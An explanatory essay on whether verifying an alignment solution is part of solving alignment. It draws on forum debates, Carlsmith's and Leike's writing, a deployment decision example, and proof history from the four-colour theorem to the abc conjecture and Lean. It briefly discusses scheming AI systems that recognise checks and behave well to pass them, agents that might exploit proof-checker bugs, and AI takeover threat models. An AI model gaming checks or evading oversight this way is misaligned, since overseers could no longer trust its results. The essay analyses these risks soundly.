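# Whether verifying an alignment solution is part of solving the alignment problem

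## The claim and the terms it needs

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. People in the field often speak of "solving" alignment, but they disagree about what would count as solving it. Some hold that nobody has solved the problem until they can show that their solution works, just as a mathematician has to prove an answer rather than guess it. Others reply that whether an AI system is aligned doesn't depend on what anyone knows about it. The disagreement matters in practice because some organisations hope to have AI systems do alignment research, and people will then have to decide whether the results are a solution.

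A very plain version of the first view comes from a thread on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. The thread begins with a question, *Why Can't Sub-AGI Solve AI Alignment?*, whose author suspects a flaw in the reasoning but cannot find it. It dates from the GPT-4 period: one participant mentions GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as a model still to come. The author makes five assumptions, which in paraphrase run:

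1. Current AI seems aligned, as far as its abilities go.
2. Researchers of PhD level would eventually solve alignment if they had enough time.
3. PhD-level intelligence is below AGI (artificial general intelligence).
4. There is no clear reason why AI built with current techniques would become misaligned before it reaches PhD level.
5. Developers could therefore train an AI up to PhD level and let it solve alignment, without any need for it to improve itself.

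The author is least sure of the fourth assumption, but the exchange about verification grew out of the third. Someone objected that people with PhDs are generally intelligent, so an AI at that level would already be an AGI. The reply was that AGI here means an AI that can pass the Turing test, in which judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. To pass, the machine would have to match people in every respect, whereas solving alignment might take only human intelligence.

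A critic asked whether the judges were meant to give the machine the alignment problem and check its solution. The critic thought such a test would fail because it would take too long, the judges would not know how to verify a solution robustly, and some people with PhDs could not solve alignment either. The plan's defender replied that if people can think of a problem, solve it and verify the solution, then judges can give the machine that problem, and a machine that cannot solve it fails the test. The defender said that some people of PhD level can solve alignment and some can verify a solution, "which is likely easier", so an AI that cannot solve alignment would not pass. The defender granted that a simplified test, with shorter time limits and fewer participants, would be much more feasible. The defender was then asked the question that matters here: how would anyone verify a solution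 to the alignment problem, and without a method in mind, why assume that verifying is easier than solving?

The defender conceded that the earlier message had been unclear, and said that solving the problem includes having a way to verify the solution. The defender compared this to mathematics, where one also has to show that an answer is correct.

### What the reply does to the argument

The reply changes the meaning of "solve." At the start of the argument, solving alignment could mean finding something that works and leaving someone else to check it, as a separate and probably smaller job. After the reply, it also includes showing that the solution works.

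That makes the second assumption much stronger. One can believe that researchers, given long enough, will find a way of training AI systems that happens to produce aligned ones, perhaps by luck or by trying everything, without believing that they will also come to know which attempt was the right one. The thread contains no argument for that further claim. Such a lack of argument is common. *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that researchers typically assert in a single confident sentence that alignment is solvable, sometimes with a loose analogy.

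The word "eventually" also leaves open how anyone would show that a solution works. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on alignment, does not call the problem impossible for human science if researchers had 100 years and unlimited retries. He worries about getting it right in time, on what he calls the first critical try. Unlimited retries are one way to verify a method, because a team can build a system, see it go wrong, and learn that the method was bad. If a single failure could be beyond repair, the team needs justified confidence before it switches the system on, so eventual verification is not enough. A reader can therefore accept Yudkowsky's concession and still reject the second assumption in the form the plan needs.

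If verifying is part of solving, the remark that checking is "likely easier" than solving is trivially true, because a part can't take more work than the whole. The defender needed checking to be easier than *finding* a solution, and the reply gives no reason to think it is. Suppose that finding a method takes two years and showing that it works takes another ten. Verifying then takes less work than solving, at ten years against twelve, but five times as much work as finding.

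This doesn't refute the plan, but it means the PhD-level AI has to deliver more. Under the new meaning, an AI that returns a promising training method has done only part of the job. It must also justify the method in a way people can follow and assess, because otherwise they have only an answer that may be right.

### Alignment, methods and specifications

Another participant in the thread complained that "solve" sounds too binary and final for the real difficulty, and asked what it would mean. Defining some terms helps, and all of them can be illustrated with the example of a company that trains an AI assistant to be honest with its users.

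An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably pursues what its designers or users intend, including in situations where nobody has tested it. For the assistant, honesty is one part of this. Most of the difficulty lies in the untested situations. An assistant that tells the truth throughout the company's tests but lies when a lie would go unnoticed is not aligned, however good its record. The plan's first assumption, that current AI *seems* aligned, is a claim about its record.

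How much alignment requires depends on the system. One participant in the thread said that an ordinary statistical spam filter is, in a valid sense, aligned, because it does its job, is safe to use and deceives nobody. The participant suggested that people who call present-day chatbots aligned mostly mean something similar, but that systems that act in wider contexts will have to meet standards that make no sense for a spam filter or even a chatbot.

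An *alignment method* is a procedure for building or training a system that is meant to make it aligned. It is distinct from any system it produces. For example, one participant in the thread imagined generating about a quadrillion tokens (the word fragments on which language models train) of artificial text. The text would cover everything that an ordinary training set covers, including people behaving badly, but it would also feature a character called "AI" whose every thought and act is moral and concerned with human well-being. Special markers would enclose everything this character says or does. After training a model on the text, developers would start each of its answers inside the markers and cut the answer off if the model began writing outside them. The model would understand how liars behave but speak only as an honest character. The participant didn't know whether this would work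 and said that no one yet does. If the proposal is sound, it was already a working alignment method when it was written, but nobody could have justified saying so. The dispute is largely about whether to call such a method a solution.

A *specification* is an exact statement of the property that someone wants to check. "The assistant is honest" is too vague to be one. "The assistant never says anything false" is more exact but describes the wrong property, because it rules out honest mistakes. "Users rate the assistant's answers as honest" is too lenient, because a skilled liar could satisfy it. "The assistant never asserts what it internally represents as false" comes closer, but it requires an account of what it means for a neural network to represent something as false. Alignment as a whole is even harder to specify. Jan Leike, writing as an alignment researcher at OpenAI in *What could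 a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, admitted that his field did not know exactly what it means for a system to be fully aligned.

### Verification and superintelligence

*Verification* means reaching justified confidence that a stated property holds. Proof is its strongest form, but tests, inspection of a model's internal workings, and experience with similar systems can also justify some confidence. How much they justify has to be argued case by case. The confidence must rest on good grounds, so the company's enthusiasm for its assistant isn't enough. The stated property must also be the one that people care about. Conclusive evidence that users rate the assistant as honest, for example, doesn't verify that it is honest.

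In his post, Leike sketched a once-and-for-all solution that includes verification as one of four components, in line with the forum participant's view. A formal theory would make it possible to state mathematically what it means for a system to be aligned. A process for eliciting values would find out what people care about and aggregate it somehow. Training techniques would produce fully aligned systems. Formal verification tools would then prove, in the language of the theory, that the trained system is aligned with those values. But Leike said his team worked to a far lower standard, a system aligned well enough to help with further alignment research without causing harm or grabbing power. Its approach was iterative and rested on a few informal ideas, including that evaluation is easier than generation. He called this "quite unsatisfactory", though he also reported real progress.

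A *superintelligence* is an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. It matters to the argument because the most obvious way to check an assistant's honesty is to see whether its answers are true, which works only while somebody can tell. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, calls this output-focused verification and contrasts it with process-focused verification, which examines whatever produced the answer. If the assistant gives the year of a treaty, a user can look it up. If it designs a drug that no living chemist understands, the company has to ask how the assistant arrived at the design and whether to trust that process. Carlsmith suggests that large parts of the alignment problem amount to coping with changes in how far people can rely on checking outputs.

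A definition of a solution must also specify how powerful a system the solution has to cover. In a forum version of the essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith sets aside a very modest standard that requires only building a system that performs one technologically demanding feat with less than a 50% chance of killing everyone. He also doesn't require confidence that a solution will keep working up to the most intelligent system that physics allows. A higher standard requires more verification, and a person who says "unsolved" may have a more powerful system in mind than the person who says "solved".

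### A system, a method or a piece of research

The claim that verification is part of solving alignment doesn't specify what must be verified. It could be a single finished system. For the honest assistant, the claim would be that this particular assistant, with its current parameters, answers every question from its users honestly. A comment under *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, fits this reading. The commenter argues that anyone with an automated system competent at managing and negotiating has the solution to managing and negotiating, and that solving alignment likewise means having a system that wins against its competitors while acting in the general best interest. Leike's theorem is also about a system.

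A claim about a method is much broader, because it covers every assistant the company trains this way, including next year's, which will have more data and computing power behind it. For the claim to be true, all of them must answer honestly, whatever their users ask. Good results with a few assistants are weak support for that. Suppose that one training run in ten produces an assistant that lies. Three runs in a row will still all produce honest assistants about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so a company could verify three assistants perfectly and still have a method that fails regularly. This calculation also assumes that later runs resemble earlier ones, which greater capability puts in doubt. Inferring from the method to an assistant is much safer. A company that has verified its method can trust each new assistant, provided that the company followed the procedure and stayed within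 the conditions for which the method holds.

Verifying a piece of research is different again. A paper might report that the training method halves the number of lies on a set of questions. Verifying the paper means checking that the experiment took place as described, that the statistics are right and that the conclusion follows. The paper can pass all these checks even if the method falls well short of producing honest assistants, because it reported only a reduction in lies on those questions. A badly flawed paper could also describe an excellent method.

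The thought experiment in *Fake alignment solutions*, a forum post, helps tell these apart. A group produces an elegant and very complicated description of what people value, together with a way of putting it into a neural network. Every leading expert studies the proposal for a very long time and finds no flaw. The group then tries it on a weak AI, which at once stops deceiving its supervisors and starts to act kindly and reasonably. The experts have examined a piece of research, and the group has tested one weak system. The important question is whether the method will work on a strong AI. Both results are some evidence that it will, but concluding that from either one takes a further argument, which the story doesn't include.

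Expert reading also assumes that the experts are able to judge the work. A participant in the LessWrong thread compared outsourcing alignment to Aristotle commissioning a quantum computer from modern physicists. Aristotle would lack the concepts to specify what he wanted, and he could not check the work because he would be wrong about which of the physicists' assumptions were correct. The same participant doubted that alignment has to be that hard, and cited the quadrillion-token proposal as a simple idea that would take enormous labour. The comparison is therefore an argument against outsourcing the research only to the extent that a solution would rest on ideas its human readers don't have.

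The plan to let a PhD-level AI solve alignment needs all of these verifications. People have to trust the AI while it works, and its research describes a method that developers will then apply to systems more capable than the AI itself. "Verification is part of solving" could be a demand to verify the AI, the research or the method. Somebody might accept that demand for the method but waive it for the AI, on the grounds that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it.

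The claim would be true by definition if "solve" meant "solve and show". Critics think it confuses a fact about the assistant with a fact about what its makers know, and Carlsmith, one of them, denies that solving the problem strictly requires verification. Two further questions are whether anyone can verify the alignment of a system that behaves well in tests and may one day understand more than its testers do, and how researchers and funders should treat a method that may well work but that nobody yet knows how to check.

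## Whether an unverified solution is still a solution

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith (2024) says that solving alignment does not strictly require verification. This follows from how he defines the goal. He wants to avoid a takeover by AI systems that act flagrantly against the intentions and interests of their designers and users, and to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as an end to disease. Access means being in a position to get the benefits, so a society that could cure cancer with its AI systems but chooses not to still has access.

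He then distinguishes three ways of not failing. People *avoid* the alignment problem if no bad takeover happens and they never build superintelligent agents, meaning superintelligences that understand their own situation and plan far ahead. Humanity is avoiding the problem now. People *handle* the problem if they build such agents and no takeover follows, even if the agents sit in a sealed box and do nothing useful. They *solve* it if they also gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence and can elicit a significant part of those benefits from the agents, which means getting the agents to use abilities they already have in the way people want. The agents don't have to share human values, so restraining them would count as solving the problem if people still got the work they wanted.

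Carlsmith breaks any AI safety goal into six components and fills them in for this one.

| Component | What it covers | What solving alignment requires |
|---|---|---|
| Capability profile | What the system can do | Long-range planning, with abilities far beyond human ones |
| Safety properties | What the system must not do | It neither causes nor joins a bad takeover |
| Elicitation | What work people can get from it | Enough to contribute significantly to the main benefits |
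| Competitiveness | How the techniques compare with the alternatives | Good enough that nobody else causes a takeover with a less safe system |
| Verification | How confident people want to be about the first four | Strictly speaking, none |
| Scaling | How confident people want to be that the techniques would work on more capable systems | Strictly speaking, none |

The entry for verification is "none" because the system only has to have the right properties. Its makers don't need to know that it has them or why, let alone prove it. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should be aiming for a proof.

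Carlsmith defines the goal as a state of affairs in which there is no takeover and the benefits are within reach. The definition doesn't include anyone's confidence in the solution. Someone who thinks that solving a problem partly means knowing the answer will reject this definition, and the entry in the table gives them no further reason to accept it. The entry is therefore not an independent argument against the forum participant who said that solving includes verifying.

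### What goes wrong without verification

Carlsmith nevertheless spends a good part of his notes on verification. He uses the word broadly enough that people can verify, without looking, that no giant pot of green spaghetti is floating on the far side of the sun. He calls a plan a "cross-your-fingers" strategy if it relies on a property without justified confidence that the property holds. He admits that real cases come in degrees, and he suspects that such strategies will be common.

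His first complaint about them is that they leave the risk in place. Suppose people are about to give a superintelligent agent an instruction, and they are safe only if the agent won't respond by trying to take over. If they are unsure whether it will, they are just as unsure whether giving the instruction will start a takeover. The agent may be harmless, but they have to decide without knowing that.

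Knowing whether an AI did what was asked is also useful when there is no threat of a takeover. People who ask for a new type of solar cell want to know whether it works. If it doesn't, they can usually try again, because they are still in charge and can retrain the AI if they notice the problem in reasonable time. Carlsmith mentions an exception that matters for the plan to let an AI solve alignment. If an AI is asked for research on preventing takeovers and produces badly flawed work, a takeover can follow even though that AI wasn't aiming for one.

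His remaining reason is that checking for a property is often how it gets into a system. Developers shape today's models by scoring their outputs and adjusting the models to score higher. If the developers can't tell honest answers from dishonest ones, they can't reward the honest ones. Engineers in other fields also try something, look at the result and change the design. But a process can sometimes remove a fault that nobody has detected. Pasteurisation, for example, kills bacteria in milk that nobody has tested.

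A team that can't check its work will usually fail to build what it wants, which makes lucky solutions less likely. But checking can help produce a solution without being part of it, just as scales keep a baker from spoiling many cakes without being part of the cake. The checking done during training also doesn't verify the finished system, because that system will also meet situations that nobody scored.

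### What changed in the revised essay

Carlsmith published a revised essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, in February 2025. It calls his two goals Safety and Benefits, and mostly replaces "takeover" with "loss of control", because humans could lose power to many AI systems that never work together. Solving the problem now means achieving both goals while building superintelligent agents and becoming able to safely elicit their *main* beneficial capabilities, whereas in the notes a significant portion of the benefits was enough. "Handling" now covers only people who have built the agents but cannot safely use them for most of what they are good for, perhaps because they can trust the agents only with mathematical research.

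The revised essay doesn't include the six components or the statement that no verification is necessary. Most of its definition still concerns what happens, regardless of what anyone knows, but the phrase "becoming able" is ambiguous. Suppose a laboratory has ten superintelligent agents, exactly one of them is safe, and nobody can tell which. In one sense the laboratory is able to get safe help, because one of its choices would work, just as anyone is able to open a combination lock by entering the right numbers. In the more usual sense, a person who doesn't know the combination can't open the lock. On that reading, the revised definition does require some knowledge, at least of which agent to use.

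Later in the series, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith also treats checking as separate from safety progress. He lists three "security factors" that a civilisation needs. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a development carries, and capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when necessary. A civilisation could therefore make excellent safety progress but be poor at judging how much it had made.

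### Three senses of "solved"

A lucky case shows what people disagree about. Suppose the company with the honest assistant trained it on a certain mix of text because of a theory that this mix makes models honest. The theory is false, since the mix generally doesn't have that effect, but this time the random numbers at the start of training happened to produce an assistant that is honest in every situation. The company ran only a few shallow tests before release, so it has no good grounds for believing the assistant is this honest.

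If "solved" describes a *fact about the world*, the company has solved the problem for this assistant, and solving does not include verifying. There are good reasons to use the word this way. Suppose people had lived safely and well with superintelligent systems for two centuries without anyone working out why the systems were safe. It would be odd to tell them that alignment was still an unsolved problem that might kill them, since by hypothesis it won't. It would be even odder if the problem became solved on the day somebody published a proof, when no system had changed. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, allows for something like their situation when he writes that the default path might be "objectively safe, even if subjectively risky".

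A solution in this sense can be short-lived. Carlsmith accepts that a loss of control could soon follow a solution, for instance because a less cautious developer's AI had already escaped. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* goes further and compares alignment to a marriage, which people have to keep up because both partners change. If that is right, relying on luck is risky, because the luck has to hold again after every change. An assistant with a 90% chance of staying honest through each yearly update has only about a 35% chance of staying honest through ten (0.9^10). A company that can detect a lapse can correct it before the next update.

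"Solved" can also describe an *achievement of the solver*. A company that builds an honest assistant by luck hasn't solved anything in this sense, just as a student who ticks the right box at random hasn't solved the equation. The student lacks competence, but competence doesn't have to include knowing how to check the answer. Most teachers would say that a student who used the right method had solved the equation, even if she had no idea how to check her answer. So even in this sense, solving a problem doesn't strictly require verifying the solution. It requires success that comes from skill or understanding, and checking is how people usually acquire those and how others recognise them. If an outside laboratory later showed conclusively that the company's assistant was honest, that still wouldn't make it the company's achievement, because the company succeeded by luck.

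In the third sense, a solution is a *result others can rely on*. An honest assistant whose honesty has not been verified would serve a hospital well, but the hospital has no reason to choose it over a competitor's assistant that lies and makes an equally good impression. An unverified solution is not a solution in this sense, because other people can rely on a result only if good grounds for trusting it exist and reach them.

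OpenAI adopted this sense when it set up a team to align superintelligence. In a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it counted as part of the job giving other machine learning and AI safety researchers enough evidence and argument to convince them that the problem was solved. The evidence also has to be the kind that *ought* to convince them, since a community can accept a bad argument or reject a good one. The footnote's next sentence allows that OpenAI might not be highly confident in its "solutions". This uses the word in a weaker sense, since it includes solutions that their own makers doubt.

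Grounds may also exist but fail to reach the people who need them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives an example from Chernobyl. According to the commenter, at least two people had independently worked out, in classified reports, how a reactor of that type could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The manuals forbade operators to let the reactor get close to those conditions. But the control system didn't display a key value that the operators needed, and a computer in a separate building had to calculate it. If this account is right, the knowledge existed, but the operators couldn't act on it.

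The plan from the LessWrong thread needs a solution in the third sense, because developers are supposed to use what the AI delivers to build more powerful systems. The critics are right that whether the AI's method works doesn't depend on what anyone knows, but the developers still have to decide whether to use it.

### Deciding whether to deploy

Some invented numbers show how much the missing knowledge can matter. Suppose that an alignment method works with probability 0.7. Deploying an aligned system is worth 1, deploying a misaligned one costs 100, and waiting is worth 0. The expected value of deploying without a check is

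0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 100 = −29.3.

Waiting is much better, even though the system is probably aligned. Deploying is better than waiting only if alignment is more than 100 times as likely as misalignment, which means a probability of alignment above 100/101, or about 99%. A team that is 95% sure should still wait, because the expected value of deploying is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05.

A good enough check can supply the missing confidence. In the example, the odds of alignment start at 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. By Bayes' rule, passing a check multiplies those odds by the probability that an aligned system passes divided by the probability that a misaligned one does. Raising the odds to 100 to 1 takes a ratio of about 43, so a check that passes 90% of aligned systems can pass at most about 2.1% of misaligned ones. A check that passes half of the misaligned systems at most doubles the odds, to about 4.67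 to 1, which is far too low.

With a check that passes 90% of aligned systems and 1% of misaligned ones, the team can deploy the systems that pass and hold back the rest. The expected value is then 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.01 × 100, or 0.33. A perfect check would raise it to 0.7. Either check changes which systems the team deploys, but neither improves any of the systems, three in ten of which are still misaligned.

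A lucky outcome can therefore mislead. A team that deploys without checking has a 70% chance of a good outcome, and if it gets one, people will truthfully say that its system was aligned. But deploying was still a terrible decision on the evidence the team had, just as running a red light is a bad decision even if the driver arrives safely.

The ratio of 43 can also fall depending on how the team uses the check. Suppose a check always passes aligned systems and passes a misaligned one 2% of the time, for a ratio of 50. If the team repeats it up to ten times on the same system and accepts any pass, a misaligned system gets through about 18% of the time, assuming independent runs, and the ratio falls to about 5.5. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives a related warning about the company's own trial-and-error approach. Using the same tests many times creates selection pressure that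 undermines them, because developers who keep changing a model until it passes may end up with one that passes without being aligned. A system that schemes, meaning it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal, could lower the ratio further. If it recognises the check and behaves well throughout, it passes as often as an aligned system does. The ratio is then 1, and a pass is no evidence that the system is aligned.

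The assumption that waiting is worth 0 favours caution. Suppose instead that a rival will deploy its own system if the team waits, that the rival's method works with probability 0.5, and that the team could prevent this by deploying first. Waiting is then worth 0.5 − 50 = −49.5, which is worse than the −29.3 for deploying unchecked. Carlsmith's competitiveness component addresses this danger, and his later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is about capability restraint. Without some restraint on rivals, a team can have a reason to use a solution it knows is unverified.

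### When there is a second try

Waiting is better in the example mainly because a failure means a loss of 100. Suppose instead that the team can undo a failure by shutting the misaligned system down after it causes some trouble, for a total loss of 1. Deploying unchecked is then worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, which is better than waiting. With these odds, deploying unchecked is better as long as the loss from a failure is less than about 2.33 times the gain from a success. Failures of most technology can be undone like this, so people can find out whether a solution works by using it, and nobody needs to insist that it counts as a solution only after someone has verified it.

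Second tries raise the expected value further. If each attempt has a fresh 0.7 chance of success, and a success is worth 1 and a failure −1, a team that continues until it succeeds can expect about 0.43 failures and a total value of about 0.57. This assumes that the team notices each failure and that the attempts are independent. If 0.7 is instead the chance that the method works at all, repeating it after a failure gains nothing, and the team needs a different method.

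But the argument applies again even if only some failures are irreversible. Suppose that most failures do 1 unit of harm and a few do 100. Deploying an unverified solution stops being worthwhile once more than about 1.3% of failures are the more harmful kind. Someone who wants to skip verification because mistakes are usually correctable therefore has to show that nearly all of them are correctable.

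People disagree about how far alignment failures can be corrected. In his essay on first critical tries, Carlsmith ties the problem to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. Once an AI system has this ability, people's safety depends on what it chooses to do, and they may not know when it has gained the ability. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single system from gaining it, for example by keeping power widely distributed. He is less hopeful about preventing a group of AI systems from gaining it together, since people may need some superintelligent systems to keep others in check.

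Carlsmith also argues that having only one try isn't frightening in itself. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water gets no second try if the water is poisoned, but poison is so unlikely that drinking is reasonable. In terms of the example, the odds that the water is safe are far above the threshold before anyone tests it. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, because they have learned enough from similar situations with lower stakes. The claim that worries Carlsmith is that AI doesn't allow this kind of learning, which he treats as separate from the claim that there will be a first critical try.

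Commenters on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* largely argue over that separation. One proposes calling a try critical if trying is likely to prevent further attempts. People who have time to send a second mission against an approaching asteroid after the first fails face a time limit, but people who rely on a shield close to Earth face a critical try, because the shield's only real test is the asteroid's arrival. Several commenters defend Yudkowsky against the charge that he thinks people can learn nothing from earlier, safer experiments. They read him as asking whether people will learn *enough*, and another participant concludes that the two sides must disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to the dangerous ones. In the decision example, this amount is the factor by which experience with weaker systems raises the odds,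 and someone who starts at 0.7 needs a factor of about 43.

Another commenter places much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because it could catch problems before it is too late, turning a critical failure into a regular one. This would be verification after deployment, and it would help by making a failure less harmful, whatever the odds of one. Given the figures above, a team that deployed at 0.7 would need to catch nearly 99% of the failures in time.

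## What mathematics demands of a solution

The forum participant who counted verification as part of solving appealed to mathematics, where a right answer alone earns little credit. Suppose a teacher asks whether the sum of two odd numbers is always even. A student who says yes is right. To prove it, she writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and adds them. The sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even for any integers a and b.

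The proof covers every pair of odd numbers, including pairs that nobody will ever write down. Anyone who knows some algebra can check each step without trusting the student. The student has also done the work of convincing people. In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, O'Neil (2012) says that this work is the responsibility of whoever claims a proof, and that other mathematicians have no duty to try to understand the argument. O'Neil adds that an argument that convinces only its author isn't a proof.

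Checking examples can't cover every case, so a false conjecture can pass hundreds of millions of tests. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). This holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one.

### True conjectures and proved ones

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, it was true before anyone thought of it. Similarly, the critics are right that a system can be aligned in every situation without anyone knowing that it is. But mathematicians wouldn't say that someone who guessed correctly about Goldbach's conjecture had solved the problem, which favours the forum participant.

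In *How to Solve It* (1945), Pólya distinguished two kinds of mathematical problem, problems to prove and problems to find. Goldbach's conjecture is a problem to prove, so guessing that it is true doesn't solve it. "Find a factor of 8051 other than 1 and itself" is a problem to find, and a student who guesses 83 has solved it, because 83 × 97 = 8051. Building an aligned system looks like a problem to find, while showing that a method produces aligned systems is a problem to prove. Comparing alignment to proving a theorem therefore doesn't settle what "solving alignment" means, because the comparison assumes that alignment is a problem to prove. But a guessed factor is acceptable mainly because anyone can check it quickly, and nobody can quickly check whether a system is aligned.

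Mathematicians can also use an unproved conjecture safely. For decades they have proved theorems that begin "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true", and those theorems will stand even if the hypothesis turns out to be false. A company that releases an unverified assistant can't attach a condition like that to the assistant's effects on users.

### Answers that come with their own check

Computer scientists have an exact definition for problems where a good answer is easy to check. Take a yes-or-no question about an input x, such as whether three colours are enough to colour a given map so that neighbouring regions always differ. The question belongs to the class NP if there is a fast checker V that works as follows:

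- If the answer for x is yes, there is some witness w, not much longer than x, for which V(x, w) accepts.
- If the answer is no, V(x, w) rejects every w.

"Fast" means that V's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x, and the same limit applies to the length of w.

For example, let x be a map with regions A, B, C and D, in which every pair except A and D shares a border. One witness is the colouring A red, B blue, C green, D red. V checks the five borders, finds two different colours at each, and accepts. A blind search might have to try all 3^4 = 81 colourings. With 50 regions there are about 7 × 10^23 colourings, but V checks at most 144 borders.

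The witness is a *certificate*, an object that comes with a solution and lets someone else check the solution without redoing the work. It doesn't matter whether an expert, a liar or a random number generator produced it. The check is *sound* because it never passes a map that needs four colours, and *complete* because every three-colourable map has a witness that passes.

If A and D also share a border, all four regions touch each other, so three colours are not enough. That short argument replaces a search for this map, but nobody knows whether every map that can't be three-coloured has a short proof of that fact. The claim "this assistant never lies to its users" has the same form as "no colouring works", because a single lie would refute it but no single honest answer can establish it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has also objected that NP contains, by definition, only problems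 whose answers are easy to check, so its existence is no evidence that alignment is one of them.

Formal proofs fit the definition too. If the question is whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols, the proof is the witness, and V is a program that checks it in time limited by a power of n.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Coq, HOL Light or Isabelle, is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check. The software reduces each proof to elementary steps, and a small component called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. One rule allows Q once the kernel has accepted both P and "P implies Q". If the kernel is sound, it rejects a faulty proof whether the mistake came from the person or AI that found the proof or from the rest of the software.

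People then have to trust the kernel, the computer that runs it, and their own reading of the formal statement. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, and how people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some of his colleagues wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless somebody told it to. Lean's users already ran important proofs through several independent checkers, reasoning that a bug in one would probably not be in the others. Breitner added a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof of its own soundness.

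### What counted as solved before others could check

Mathematicians accept most proofs without formalising them. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee's questions exposed a gap, and Wiles repaired it with Richard Taylor in 1994. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that an Anthropic model formalised a complete proof in Lean in 2026, following an exposition from 1995. By then mathematicians had counted the theorem as proved for about thirty years. Human checking worked in this case, though it sometimes fails.

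**The four-colour theorem.** Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a flaw. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a new proof. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and argued that any smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to show that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them, and therefore that no counterexample exists.

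Nobody could repeat by hand the computation in the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, but most mathematicians counted the problem as solved, though some were unhappy about it. The part of the proof written on paper was also hard to check. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to go through the proof and gave up, and they knew of nobody who had verified all of the paper part. In 1997 they published their own proof, which uses 633 map arrangements and still needs a computer. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq in 2005, the first in which a machine checked both the reasoning and the computation. By then the problem had counted as solved for almost three decades.

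The Kepler conjecture, which Johannes Kepler stated in 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with important work by his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the paper in 2005.

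Many mathematicians treated the conjecture as proved from then on, but Hales was not satisfied. In 2003 he had started Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof in HOL Light and Isabelle, and his team finished it in 2014. The referees' 99% certainty was enough for a journal, which can retract a paper. But it equals odds of 99 to 1, slightly short of the more than 100 to 1 required in the earlier deployment example.

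**The abc conjecture.** Take positive whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor and a + b = c, and let d be the product of the distinct primes that divide abc. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so d = 6, and c is larger than d. The conjecture is that, for any ε above 0, c exceeds d^(1+ε) only finitely many times. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed a proof in four long papers that set out his inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him and concluded that the step to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper fails. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal based at his institute published the papers in 2021.

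Most mathematicians did not consider the problem solved after the proof was published. Peter Woit writes in a blog post, *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, that the field has moved on and that only a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham still believes the proof. Joshi (2025) takes a separate position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, finding a gap in an earlier theorem on which Mochizuki relied and offering a theory that he says contains Mochizuki's as a special case.

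Mochizuki's group is now formalizing IUT in Lean. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki 2026) lays out five stages and reports that the group is in the early, "skeletal" part of the first, with code not yet ready for the public. The first stage assumes Theorem 3.11 and tries to derive Corollary 3.12, the disputed step. If this succeeds, it will show that the corollary follows from the theorem as the group states both in Lean. Critics could still ask whether the Lean versions match the papers and whether the theorem holds in that form. If Mochizuki is right, he has had a proof since 2012, but very few people have been able to rely on it.

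### What philosophers and computer scientists made of it

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a mathematician can survey a traditional proof, meaning read and check it from beginning to end. No mathematician had surveyed all of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem, because part of it had been done only by computer. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must allow something like an experiment in mathematics, and so change the idea of proof.

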